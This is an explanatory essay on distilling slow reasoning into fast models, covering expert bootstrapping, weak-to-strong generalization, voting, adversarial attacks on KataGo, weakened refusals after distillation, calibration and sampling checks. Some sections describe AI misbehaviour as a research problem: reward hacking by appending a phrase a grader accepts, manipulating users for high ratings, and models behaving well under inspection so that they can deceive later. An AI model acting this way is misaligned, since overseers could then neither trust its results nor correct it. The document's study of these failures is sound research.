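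The researchers had another AI system read the records of 35 to 50 past tasks, including which attempts had failed, and write 40 to 130 lines of advice. They gave this advice to GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning switched off. In one simulated household task, the model had to put a cool tomato in a microwave. Without the advice, it put the tomato in without cooling it and then looked around 20 times in a row. With the advice, which included an explanation that "cool" called for an action, the model completed the task.

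Across all household tasks, the advice raised the model's success rate from 57% to 79%, above the 71% it achieved by reasoning. On customer service for a telephone company, the advice raised the rate from 19% to 33%, still below the 45% achieved by reasoning. Singh and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to long chains of facts specific to each customer, such as which line has a fault, which plan applies and which setting the customer has just changed. These figures are imprecise because each area had only 40 to 50 test tasks. A second model also gained nothing from reasoning on some of the same tasks.

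Still, their explanation fits the experiments on distillation, and it resembles Klein's finding that fire commanders usually acted at once but deliberated when they lacked relevant experience. Similarly, a support system could use its quick mode for problems that follow a familiar pattern and its slow mode for problems that have to be worked out step by step.

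## When the slow answers are themselves wrong

A model trained on an expert's answers can be more accurate than the expert. Psychologists discovered this in the 1960s with simple formulas fitted to experts' judgments. Their explanation was that the copy averages out the expert's random errors, though it keeps the systematic ones.

### Copying a clinician

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used data that Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the scores and rated how psychotic each patient seemed. On average, their ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses.

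Goldberg then ran a regression for each clinician to find the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that clinician's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses in this step. Even so, 25 of the 29 weighted sums predicted the diagnoses better than the clinicians they were modeled on, and the average correlation rose to 0.31. When Goldberg fitted the weighted sums on about 123 patients and tested them on the other 738, they still beat 79% of the clinicians.

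The lens model equation explains why. A formula is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is G·R_e, the clinician's matching multiplied by the predictability of the diagnosis. For the average clinician, this was 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Perfect consistency added about 0.07 to accuracy, but the formula lost a little under 0.05 because clinicians had picked up some real information that a weighted sum of the scores can't express. The net gain was just under 0.03.

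Imitation therefore removes the effects of boredom, tiredness and bad days, which differ from one patient to the next, but it doesn't improve G. If a clinician gives one scale too much weight for every patient, the regression will reproduce that weight. The best possible weighted sum of the same 11 scores reached 0.46. The average model was 0.15 lower because its weights were wrong, a gap about five times as large as the gain from imitation. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if the judges have "common misconceptions" about the information, the imitation will reproduce them.

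Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians worked better than imitating a typical one, with a correlation of 0.35. A model of this average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency that imitation would correct.

The diagnoses in this study were themselves expert opinions. Goldberg labels only three of the seven patient groups "uncontaminated", presumably because the people who diagnosed them had not seen the test scores. The average model beat the average clinician in the two smaller of these three groups but lost in the largest, so the 25 wins out of 29 are less decisive than they look.

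Later research supports the general result. Psychologists call the method bootstrapping. Across the 259 tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, models of judges had a mean correlation of 0.64 with the outcome, compared with 0.55 for the judges. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) also reports that the models did better on average, but the gains varied. The gain was 0.04 for teachers predicting kindergarten children's reading scores. Clinicians estimating IQ from inkblot tests beat the models of their own judgments by about 0.15, perhaps because they combined the signs in ways a weighted sum could not capture.

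### Random errors and repeated ones

A neural network can learn rules much more complicated than a weighted sum, so it may keep more of an expert's real knowledge, but it can also learn more complicated mistakes.

Suppose a slow process answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions, 100 of each of 100 types. For simplicity, assume that all questions of one type have the same right answer and that the fast model can tell the types apart. For each type, the model learns to give the slow process's most common answer.

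| Errors of the slow process | Target accuracy | Fast model's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, on 20% of all questions | 80% | almost 100% | 80% |
| Every time, on the same 20 types | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 60% of the time, on the same 20 types | 88% | 80% | 92% |

In the first case, about 80 of the 100 training answers for each type are right, so the most common answer is almost certainly right too. The fast model differs from the slow process on a fifth of the questions and is right each time. In the second case, all the training answers for 20 types are wrong. The model cannot detect this, and a million more examples from the same slow process would not help.

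In the third case, distillation lowers accuracy on the difficult types. The slow process was right 40% of the time on them, but the model always gives the wrong answer because that answer was more common. Training on the most common answer corrects errors only where the slow process is right more often than it is wrong.

Research on mislabelled data shows a similar contrast. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025), suitably robust models can tolerate errors that are spread evenly over the wrong categories. But if the errors are concentrated in one wrong category, mislabelling 20% of the data can reduce accuracy by up to about 20%. Real errors are usually a mixture of the two. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) points out that people who label data make random slips, which are probably easy to fix, but also misjudge cases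 that are hard for anyone.

Systematic errors can be less harmful than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested models that learn from people's ratings of how much better one answer is than another. Systematic shifts in the ratings barely affected the models' performance on clean data, while random errors made it steadily worse. A shift can leave the order of the ratings unchanged, just as a teacher who marks every essay one grade too low can still tell which essay is best. Goldberg's clinicians made a more damaging kind of systematic error, because giving the wrong weight to a scale changes which patients seem most ill.

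### Students that outperform their teachers

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI studied what happens when the teacher is weaker than the student. They were interested in a future in which people have to train models that know more than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small language model on correct answers and had it answer new questions. They then trained a larger model on the small model's answers, mistakes included. They measured the result as

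performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is what the large model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% from teachers closer to their own size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

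These models are now old, but Burns and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment that separates the effects of different errors. They made two sets of answers to science questions, with the same number of mistakes in each. In one set, the mistakes came from a teacher that used part of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce them and ended up hardly better than its teacher. In the other set, the mistakes were random, and the student became much more accurate than the answers it learned from. When the researchers added random mistakes to the first teacher's answers, the student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy. As with Goldberg's clinicians, training removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

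They also made imitation trivially easy by adding the teacher's answer to the text of each question, so the student could match its training data by copying that answer. The student then recovered about 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% without the added answers.

The mistakes in the main experiments weren't random, so the students' success is surprising. Part of the reason is that they already knew a lot about the subject from their earlier training. They also struggled to reproduce a smaller model's mistakes, and the largest students copied them least. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human teachers, because future models may be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes.

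One remedy was to train the student to keep its own confident answers even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it didn't help in every setting, and it can do harm if those confident answers are wrong.

The later paper *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) looks more closely at systematic errors, using a teacher that relies partly on misleading cues. For example, photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a teacher may judge the animal partly by the background. If the proportion of unusual backgrounds is the same in the pictures the teacher labels as in those it learned from, a student with enough labels will outperform the teacher. If the proportions differ, the student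 may not outperform the teacher even with unlimited labels.

These are mathematical results about simplified models, but experiments on real image collections agreed with them. Liu and colleagues improved the students by retraining each one on the cases it was most confident about. Like the confidence method of 2023, this relies on the student being right in some cases where the teacher is wrong.

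Using several teachers does not solve the problem if they share an error. Suppose three advisers estimate that a bridge will cost $90 million, $100 million and $110 million. The true cost might be $100 million, or it might be $130 million because all three forgot the same expense. The estimates are the same in both cases, so comparing them can't show which is true. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that a shared error the teachers' answers don't reveal can change which teachers a student should learn from. Unless developers know enough about how the teachers went wrong, they need some correct answers to choose between them. The proofs cover only students that learn in a simple, linear way, which excludes ordinary training of a whole neural network, but no student can detect a shared error just by comparing its teachers' answers.

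### How errors build up

In iterated amplification, the answers from one round of training become the subanswers of the next. Suppose a person needs ten subanswers, each 98% reliable, and any mistake spoils the result. If the errors are independent, all ten are right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). If a model learns to give answers that are 82% reliable, and the person needs ten of them for a harder question, all ten will be right only about 13% of the time.

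Without independence, the figure for the first round could be anywhere from 80%, if no two errors occur together, to 98%, if they always do. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a bound on accumulated error that doesn't assume independence between steps. Under this bound, a 100-step process succeeds at least 99% of the time if each step has at most a 0.01% chance of going wrong, whatever happened before it.

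Voting can make each step more reliable. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, a standard result that *Augur* (2026) sets out. Voting would then reduce a 10% error rate to 2.8%. It would reduce the subanswers' 2% error rate to about 0.12%, so all ten would be right almost 99% of the time.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far this can go. They used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong can expect to fail after about 100. The researchers asked for each move separately and kept asking until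 one answer was a set number of votes, *k*, ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and has only one plausible wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

With a 1% error rate and a lead of four votes, the chance of completing all the moves without a mistake is about 99%. The system completed them all without a mistake, using fairly small models.

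The method works only if the right answer is likely at each step and no wrong answer is more likely. Meyerson and colleagues also threw out badly formatted answers, because a formatting mistake may signal a reasoning error that other answers share. The Towers of Hanoi suits the method because the researchers could decide in advance what counts as a step.

If three copies of a model make the same mistakes, their majority vote is as unreliable as one copy. Suppose a model always gets the same 5% of questions wrong, and has a 5% chance of error each time it answers any other question. Its overall error rate is just under 10%. Taking the majority of three votes reduces this to about 5.7%, but no number of votes can reduce it below 5%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that repeating a fallible check makes its verdict more reliable but doesn't change which answers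 it tends to accept.

Different models can share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but on average 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The comparison slightly favors the best model, since nobody can identify it without knowing some of the answers. Still, if 15 mostly accurate models had made independent errors, their majority answer would have been right much more often.

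Students distilled from one teacher tend to repeat its mistakes, as *Augur* points out, and the better they copy it, the closer their majority vote comes to the teacher's own accuracy. Something similar may happen when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes research in which the model's single answers improved over successive rounds, while voting added less and less. Voting might therefore help more in the first rounds of iterated amplification than in later ones.

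### What the 2018 experiments left open

Christiano and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from its own imperfect subanswers. In one puzzle, the model received a table that sends each of 64 items to another item, and had to say where an item would end up after up to 63 steps. The program that stood in for the person split 40 steps, for example, into 20 and then another 20. If the model got the first half wrong, the second half started from the wrong item.

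Some error did build up. The model was always less accurate than the combined process it learned from, and that process was slightly less accurate on harder questions than the model was on the easier ones below them. But these drops in accuracy were small enough that the model still learned all five puzzles. Training may have averaged out some of the errors, as in the first row of the table above.

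The program also had advantages that a person might not have. It always broke the puzzles down correctly, and it got true answers to the most basic questions, such as where the table sends a particular item. In the puzzle about finding the shortest route through a network, it also checked whether the model's proposed next point was adjacent to the current one and, when there were two good candidates, which was closer to the destination. If the answers made no sense together, it returned a question mark.

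The experiments therefore tested how the method handles the model's mistakes, but not how it handles a mistake the person keeps making. Suppose someone comparing public transport designs always forgets to ask about maintenance. The model will learn to answer without considering maintenance, and the person will rely on those answers in the next round. The combined process may become very consistent, and three copies of the model will agree, because none of them has learned that maintenance matters.

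### Answers that can be checked

In chess, a wrong evaluation eventually loses games. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as closely related to the one behind AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero also trains a fast network on the results of a slower search, but the rules of the game determine who won, so an error that the network and the search share can be discovered. A mathematical proof allows an even clearer check because a computer can verify every step, although someone still has to make sure it proves the right statement.

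Forecasts are harder to check, because one outcome says little about whether a probability was right. Over many forecasts, however, chance averages out. If an event has a true probability *q* and a forecaster gives it a probability *p*, the expected Brier score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the forecaster does best, on average, by giving the true probability. Suppose a slow process assigns 90% to a class of events that happen 70% of the time. A model that imitates it perfectly will also assign 90% and score 0.25 on average. A model trained on enough outcomes will learn to predict 70% and score 0.21.

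Goldberg's data illustrate this advantage. Researchers had derived one formula from the patients' diagnoses, using just five of the scales. It reached a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula that imitated a clinician. Goldberg recommended imitation only when nobody has reliable information about outcomes.

Training a forecaster directly on outcomes is therefore an attractive alternative to distilling careful human forecasts. It works best for questions like those in forecasting contests, which have clear answers within months. For longer forecasts, developers could use old questions whose answers are now known, but a language model may have read about what happened and could be remembering instead of predicting. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a transit system, where each result would take ten years. The city will also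 build only one of the designs, so nobody will find out how the other would have done, just as a manager never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

### When the grader rewards wrong answers

Developers often train models with rewards instead of giving them answers to copy. A person or a program grades what the model produces, and training makes behaviour that gets high grades more common. This feedback is prompt and clear, as Kahneman and Klein require, but it can still be misleading.

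Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hard mathematics problems. One grader accepts all correct solutions and a random 5% of wrong ones. The model can still raise its score only by solving more problems, so this grader does little harm. A second grader judges every solution correctly, except that it accepts anything ending in a certain phrase. If one solution in a thousand happens to end that way, this grader is right more than 99.9% of the time and looks much better than the first.

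But the model can now earn full reward by adding the phrase to every solution. If it learns this during training, it may do so every time, and the grader will then be wrong about the 70% of solutions that are incorrect. A model that only imitated the original solutions would have used the phrase in about one in a thousand. Training on rewards can therefore turn a rare systematic error in the grader into a common error in the model, so the grader's accuracy on the model's earlier answers is a poor predictor of its accuracy after training.

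Christiano and colleagues describe a more realistic version of this problem. Users' satisfaction is easy to measure and usually goes along with what is good for them, but a model trained to maximise it may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. The 2023 experiments make this more worrying, because students recovered least from weak teachers when predicting which replies people prefer, and developers use such predictions as rewards.

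A more capable source of training answers does not necessarily correct such habits. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied a small model that exploits flaws in its grading. Five training methods that reward consistency reduced this cheating by about a fifth to a quarter on average. The reduction grew to 39% when the researchers replaced some of the training answers with those of a weaker model, but shrank to about 2% when the replacements came from a much larger model.

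They suggest that the larger model's answers may have been too systematic or too unlike the small model's own. The result should be treated with caution because two conditions that used no replacement answers differed by about five percentage points, when they should have matched. The experiment also didn't test a grader that rewards wrong answers. It still suggests that developers can't judge how training answers will affect a model just from the ability of the model or person that produced them.

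### When deliberation is all there is

Some questions have neither a proof nor an outcome that would settle them. Someone who asks whether to move a parent into a care home may later regret the decision or be glad about it, but neither feeling shows whether the advice was right. A policy meant to help people a century from now raises similar questions of value, and its results will come too late to use in training a model.

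Christiano and colleagues reply that deliberation can define such a task. In their transit example, someone has to decide how much disruption to accept for a faster service, and which passengers matter most. They hope a model can learn these value judgments from the way people combine the answers to smaller questions. They say that if an outside measure of success existed, developers could let an AI system search for whatever predicted it best, without needing people to break the question down.

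Deliberation is worth using when nothing better is available, because the alternative is often somebody's first impression, and a group that has considered costs, risks and objections will usually have noticed more. A model distilled from such groups' answers may even do better than a typical meeting, because training can average out the effects of who was tired or who spoke first.

Even if the right ethical answer is whatever people would conclude after ideal reflection, an actual committee may fall short of that ideal in the same way every time, for example by neglecting people who are not in the room. That gives us less reason to be confident in its answers, and a model trained on its advice would learn the same neglect. Parts of the advice may still be checkable. Records can show whether a claim about the cost of care is true, or whether similar transit projects have run over budget,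 but they can't show how to weigh a parent's safety against her wish to stay at home.

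## Unfamiliar inputs and how to check a distilled model

Even if every slow answer is right, a distilled model learns only from the questions in its training data. Hogarth's distinction between where people learn a judgment and where they use it applies to models too. For the model that reviews engineering designs, the learning setting is the questions the slow process answered, and the setting of use is whatever people ask the finished model.

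Training may not cover some of the questions a distilled model is later asked. If all the training designs were for steel bridges, the model has had no examples of rot in timber bridges. Given a timber bridge, it may apply what it learned about steel, like a nurse who judges newborns by the signs of infection in adults.

The model's fidelity can also fall when the mix of questions changes, even if training covered every kind. Suppose the model agrees with the slow process on 99% of routine designs and 80% of unusual ones. If 5% of designs are unusual, its fidelity is about 98%. If engineers start sending it mainly the designs that puzzle them, and half of these are unusual, its fidelity falls to about 90%.

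Finally, the model's own answers can change the inputs it gets later. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and at each step the model has a 1% chance of doing something the slow process would never do. This will happen at least once in about 40% of tasks. The model must then continue from a situation the slow process never reached, so the training data may contain no example of how to recover. People also adapt to a model's answers. If engineers notice that it rarely flags problems in designs that come with a long list of safety standards, they will probably attach longer lists.

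### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its fast network learned from a slower search and from the results of games the program played against itself, as AlphaZero's did. KataGo became far stronger than any human player, at least in ordinary games.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program only to beat KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It was bad enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it, but it beat KataGo by steering the game towards an unusual kind of position, with a large ring of stones, which KataGo badly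 misjudged. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of their online games, without help from a computer.

More search time helped KataGo only a little. When it examined ten million positions before each move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The slow search had much the same weakness as the fast network, so someone who checked only whether the two agreed could easily have missed that weakness.

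KataGo's developer, David Wu, explained the likely cause in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later research. Such rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so the network has too little data to learn them well, and what it learns about ordinary fights between groups of stones does not carry over to them. A comment on *Go has been un-solved*, an earlier online discussion, suggests that the network had learned a shortcut that works in more than 99.9% of cases. Scoring by the rules of Go would have exposed the error in any game where it mattered, but training included hardly any such games.

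### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, which Wu had already tried, was to start a small fraction of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. The improved KataGo never lost to the original attacking program. But after more training against the improved KataGo, the attacking program won again with a slight variation of the same strategy.

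For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds training an attacker to find weaknesses and then training KataGo to resist it. The final version beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a new one, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, won 81% of games against it. The third defence replaced the network with one of a quite different design, which also lost to attacks based on rings, so the original network's design is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program only meets an opponent that plays as it does.

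The defences made attacks harder to find, but they didn't teach KataGo to handle rings in general. It had to learn each variation almost separately, even though human players saw only slight differences between them and found them about equally easy to handle.

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Even with these advantages, people in the Go world had thought that a single win would be a success for him. He won the deciding game with ordinary, cautious play, avoiding fights and securing territory. The match suggests that KataGo's lead over the best humans is smaller than many people believed, but it doesn't test whether the blind spot is still there.

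### What a good average can hide

A program's average success rate depends on the mix of cases it is tested on. If a program always loses from a position that comes up in one ordinary game in 100,000, its success rate falls by at most a thousandth of a percentage point, so no ordinary test would reveal the weakness. But an opponent who knows how to reach the position can make it come up in every game. Players had used KataGo widely since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited its weaknesses before they did.

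The Go results are weak evidence about how often a distilled model will fail in ordinary use, because the researchers had to search hard for the failures. Wang and colleagues also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The results matter most where very good average performance gives little reassurance, either because people gain by fooling the model, as loan applicants might, or because even one failure would be disastrous.

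### Refusing harmful requests after distillation

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. If they then distil a careful teacher's answers to harmless questions into the model, the training data will contain no refusals, and the model's behaviour on harmful requests may change unintentionally.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested this with three small "student" models that had already been trained to refuse harmful requests. Each student learned from a larger safety-trained model of the same family, using a standard set of harmless instructions. They wrote the instructions either as plain text or in the chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's words from the model's. They then tested every student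 in the chat format. The table shows how often the students complied with harmful requests on two of the four tests.

| Student | Test | Before | After plain-text distillation | After chat-format distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SORRY-Bench | 27% | 27% | 31% |
| Llama | HarmBench | 12% | 30% | 40% |
| Gemma | SORRY-Bench | 16% | 19% | 51% |
| Gemma | HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 20% |
| Qwen | SORRY-Bench | 36% | 35% | 41% |
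| Qwen | HarmBench | 18% | 18% | 31% |

Distillation in the chat format made every student less safe, sometimes much less. The teacher isn't necessarily the cause. When the researchers trained Gemma on the same instructions and their reference answers, without a teacher, it complied with 53% of SORRY-Bench requests, slightly more than after distillation. On HarmBench, however, Llama complied with 40% of requests after distillation and about 23% after training without a teacher.

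Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the format of the student's training data is the main cause, but their figures don't support this well. When only the student used the chat format, Gemma complied with 18% of the SORRY-Bench requests, about the same as when neither model used it. Compliance rose sharply only when both the teacher and the student used it. The study also compares each student with the same model before distillation, not with its teacher, so it shows that distillation can weaken a student's refusals but not how far they fall short of the teacher's.

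Similarly, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* that models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were generally less safe than the same models before distillation.

An obvious remedy is to add the missing cases back into training. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes a way to repair a model that has lost its refusals while learning a specialised task. The repaired model learns to copy the original, safe model on harmful requests and the specialised model on its task. This should help with the kinds of harmful request that developers think to include, but the Go experiments are a reason to test the repaired model on other kinds too.

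### Confidence on familiar and unfamiliar questions

A distilled model can remain confident when a question is outside its competence, so its confidence is not a reliable warning. In the games KataGo lost to Wang and colleagues' program, its network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. These predictions were much less accurate than the ones it made in games against itself, where the positions were familiar from training.

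An unfamiliar question may not look unusual. Tseng and colleagues found another weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. Wu noted that similar arrangements of stones occur fairly often in ordinary games, where they are harmless because the rule almost never matters. The network's predictions for these positions didn't change with the version of the rule being used. A program that flagged strange-looking positions would probably have missed this one. Similarly, a therapist gets no warning when the future of a patient who seems ordinary is impossible to predict.

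Language models can state their confidence as a number, and training affects how informative that number is. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained three small reasoning models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions came from a model the same size as the largest of the three, and each ended with a confidence rating from 0 to 10. The researchers discarded about 2,000 of the 10,000 solutions because the final answers were wrong. This is a sensible way to improve accuracy, but it left ratings that were too high on the whole. A model that copied those ratings would learn to be confident about almost everything.

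Sun and colleagues corrected for this by spreading the ratings further down the scale while keeping their order. They then gave the models new problems and rewarded them for good calibration as well as right answers. The model that wrote the solutions had got most of these problems wrong. The calibration reward was one minus the Brier score, so it was highest on average when a model stated its true chance of being right.

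These models scored 42.4% better on reliability, the researchers' term for how informative the confidence ratings were, than similar models rewarded only for right answers, and they were about as accurate. This is good evidence that training can improve calibration with little loss of accuracy. But the figure is an average over four sets of questions, three of them in mathematics, so it doesn't show how well the improvement carries over to subjects unlike the training problems. The models also wrote out their reasoning before rating it, which a model that answers at once can't do.

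Yu and colleagues kept only questions on which repeated runs agreed. This filter may cause the same overconfidence, because the model is trained on few questions that deserve a hesitant answer.

A student can also be overconfident because it has copied its teacher's confidence too well. Suppose a slow process is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and always states 90% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. A fast model gives the same answer on 80% of the questions and copies the stated confidence on all of them. If its disagreements are unrelated to the slow process's mistakes, it is right on

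0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of the questions, but it still states 90%. The confidence was right for the process that did the work and is wrong for the model that skipped it.

The reward that Sun and colleagues used avoids this problem because it compares each model's confidence with that model's own results, but it requires known answers. Without them, engineers could still train a model to estimate how likely it is to match the slow process. That estimate would be enough to decide which questions to send back, but not to show how likely the answer is to be true.

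### Checking a sample against the slow process

Since a model's confidence may be misleading, someone has to check its answers. Engineers can measure its fidelity in use as follows:

1. Draw questions at random from those that people have recently asked the model, not from its training data.
2. Run the slow process on each question. Any people involved shouldn't see the model's answer first, because it might influence them.
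3. Compare the two answers by a rule chosen in advance. Two moves in chess may be equally good, and two reviews of a design may describe the same risk in different words.
4. Look for a pattern in the disagreements. If the model does badly on timber bridges, for example, send questions about timber bridges to the slow process and add its answers to the training data.

Suppose engineers check 300 questions and find no disagreements. If the true disagreement rate were 1%, each question would have a 99% chance of agreement, and the chance of 300 agreements in a row would be

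0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5%. With a higher disagreement rate, such a run would be even less likely. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, *n* checks without a disagreement put the rate below about 3/*n*, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. A single disagreement among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

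This limit applies only to the mix of questions the sample was drawn from. If 2% of the questions concern timber bridges, a sample of 300 will contain about six. If the model agrees with the slow process on all six, its disagreement rate on timber bridges could still be as high as 39%. If a new customer then raises the share of timber-bridge questions to 30%, disagreements about timber bridges alone could affect about 12% of all questions, even though the model passed the earlier check.

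A random sample of 300 questions has a 97% chance of missing a kind of question that makes up one in 10,000. Engineers can deal with this by checking extra questions of any kind that is rare but important, but only if they have thought of that kind. For example, before 2022 nobody would have known to check Go positions with large rings.

When a model carries out long tasks, the sample should include questions from the middle of those tasks, starting from the situation the model's own earlier steps created. The slow process can then show what to do after a mistake it would never have made itself. Adding these answers to the training data helps supply examples that the slow process's own work lacks.

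The slow process may also give different answers to the same question. If it gives its usual answer to a yes-or-no question only nine times out of ten, engineers would find about 30 disagreements in 300 checks even if the distilled model always gave that usual answer. Engineers can detect this by running the slow process twice on some of the questions, since the two runs would agree only 82% of the time.

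These checks all measure fidelity. If the slow process always omits maintenance costs, a model that also omits them will pass every check. To measure accuracy, engineers need evidence that doesn't come from the slow process, such as a proof, a physical test of a joint, or a record of which bridges later needed repairs. They may have such evidence for only some questions, and those may not be typical. For instance, faults that appear within a year may be easier to predict than faults that take thirty years to appear.

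### Oversight during training

Sampling is good at measuring common failures. Hubinger describes a check for rare, catastrophic ones that takes place during training, instead of after it. In iterated amplification, the target changes as the model improves. Each time the target changes, a person, with the model's help, inspects the new model before training continues. The person uses tools to examine the network's internal workings and looks for inputs that make it behave badly. If the inspection finds a serious problem, the developers can fix it or try a different approach.

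A deliberate search has a clear advantage over a random sample, since finding KataGo's blind spot required a deliberate search. Repeating the search throughout training also makes sense if problems are easier to detect when they first appear. Hubinger is particularly worried about deception, in which a model behaves well under inspection so that it can behave differently later. Once a model has become deceptive, it may hide the evidence of its deception.

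The proposal relies on the inspector being at least as capable as whatever the model has learned to imitate. Hubinger acknowledges this may not be enough. The model could surpass its target by finding a more efficient way to do the same work, and even a less capable model might hide its deception if hiding is easier than detecting. He suggests it may be easier to verify a simpler property that rules out deception. For example, a model that only tries to match a fixed standard, and doesn't choose its answers for their later effects, would have no reason to deceive.

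The Go experiments also suggest that an inspector who finds nothing has shown only that one particular search failed. KataGo went through nine rounds of attack and repair, and a new attacker still beat it. The comparison isn't exact, because Hubinger's inspector would look inside the model, while Tseng and colleagues' attackers could only play against KataGo.

### What the checks cost

Suppose the slow process costs $100 a question and the fast model $1, and people ask 10,000 questions.

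| Method | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Slow process only | $1,000,000 |
| Fast model only | $10,000 |
| Fast model, with every answer checked | $1,010,000 |
| Fast model, with 300 random checks | $40,000 |
| Fast model, with the least confident 10% of answers sent back | $110,000 |

Checking every answer with the slow process takes more work than never having trained the model, and people must still wait for that process before they can rely on any answer. Random checks take little work, but they mainly show how often the model is wrong and correct very few of its errors. Sending the model's least confident answers back to the slow process corrects more errors and still saves most of the work. Hubinger mentions a similar way to save work during training, in which the person answers more often when the model is uncertain and the model answers in the person's place when it is confident.

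How much this helps depends on whether the model is less confident on the questions where it differs from the slow process. Suppose it differs on 500 of the 10,000 questions. If 400 of these are among the 1,000 answers it sends back, only 100 disagreements remain. If its confidence is no better than chance at picking them out, it sends back about 50 and 450 remain, so the extra $100,000 is spent on removing only a tenth of the disagreements. This check would have worked even less well for KataGo in the games it lost, because its estimated chance of winning stayed close to 100% until it was too late.

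Engineers can tell which case they are in by also checking a random sample of 300 confident answers, which costs an extra $30,000. They would expect about three disagreements in the first case and 15 in the second. This is equivalent to recording how sure a professional is before the outcome is known. Engineers need to repeat the check when the mix of questions changes, because the model's confidence may be a good guide to its accuracy on steel bridges but not on timber ones.

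Sending a question back also takes time. An engineer can usually wait a day for a second look at a design, but a fire commander needs an answer within a minute and can't wait hours for a slow process. In that setting, people have to check the model before relying on it, and they need a safe course of action for when its confidence is low.
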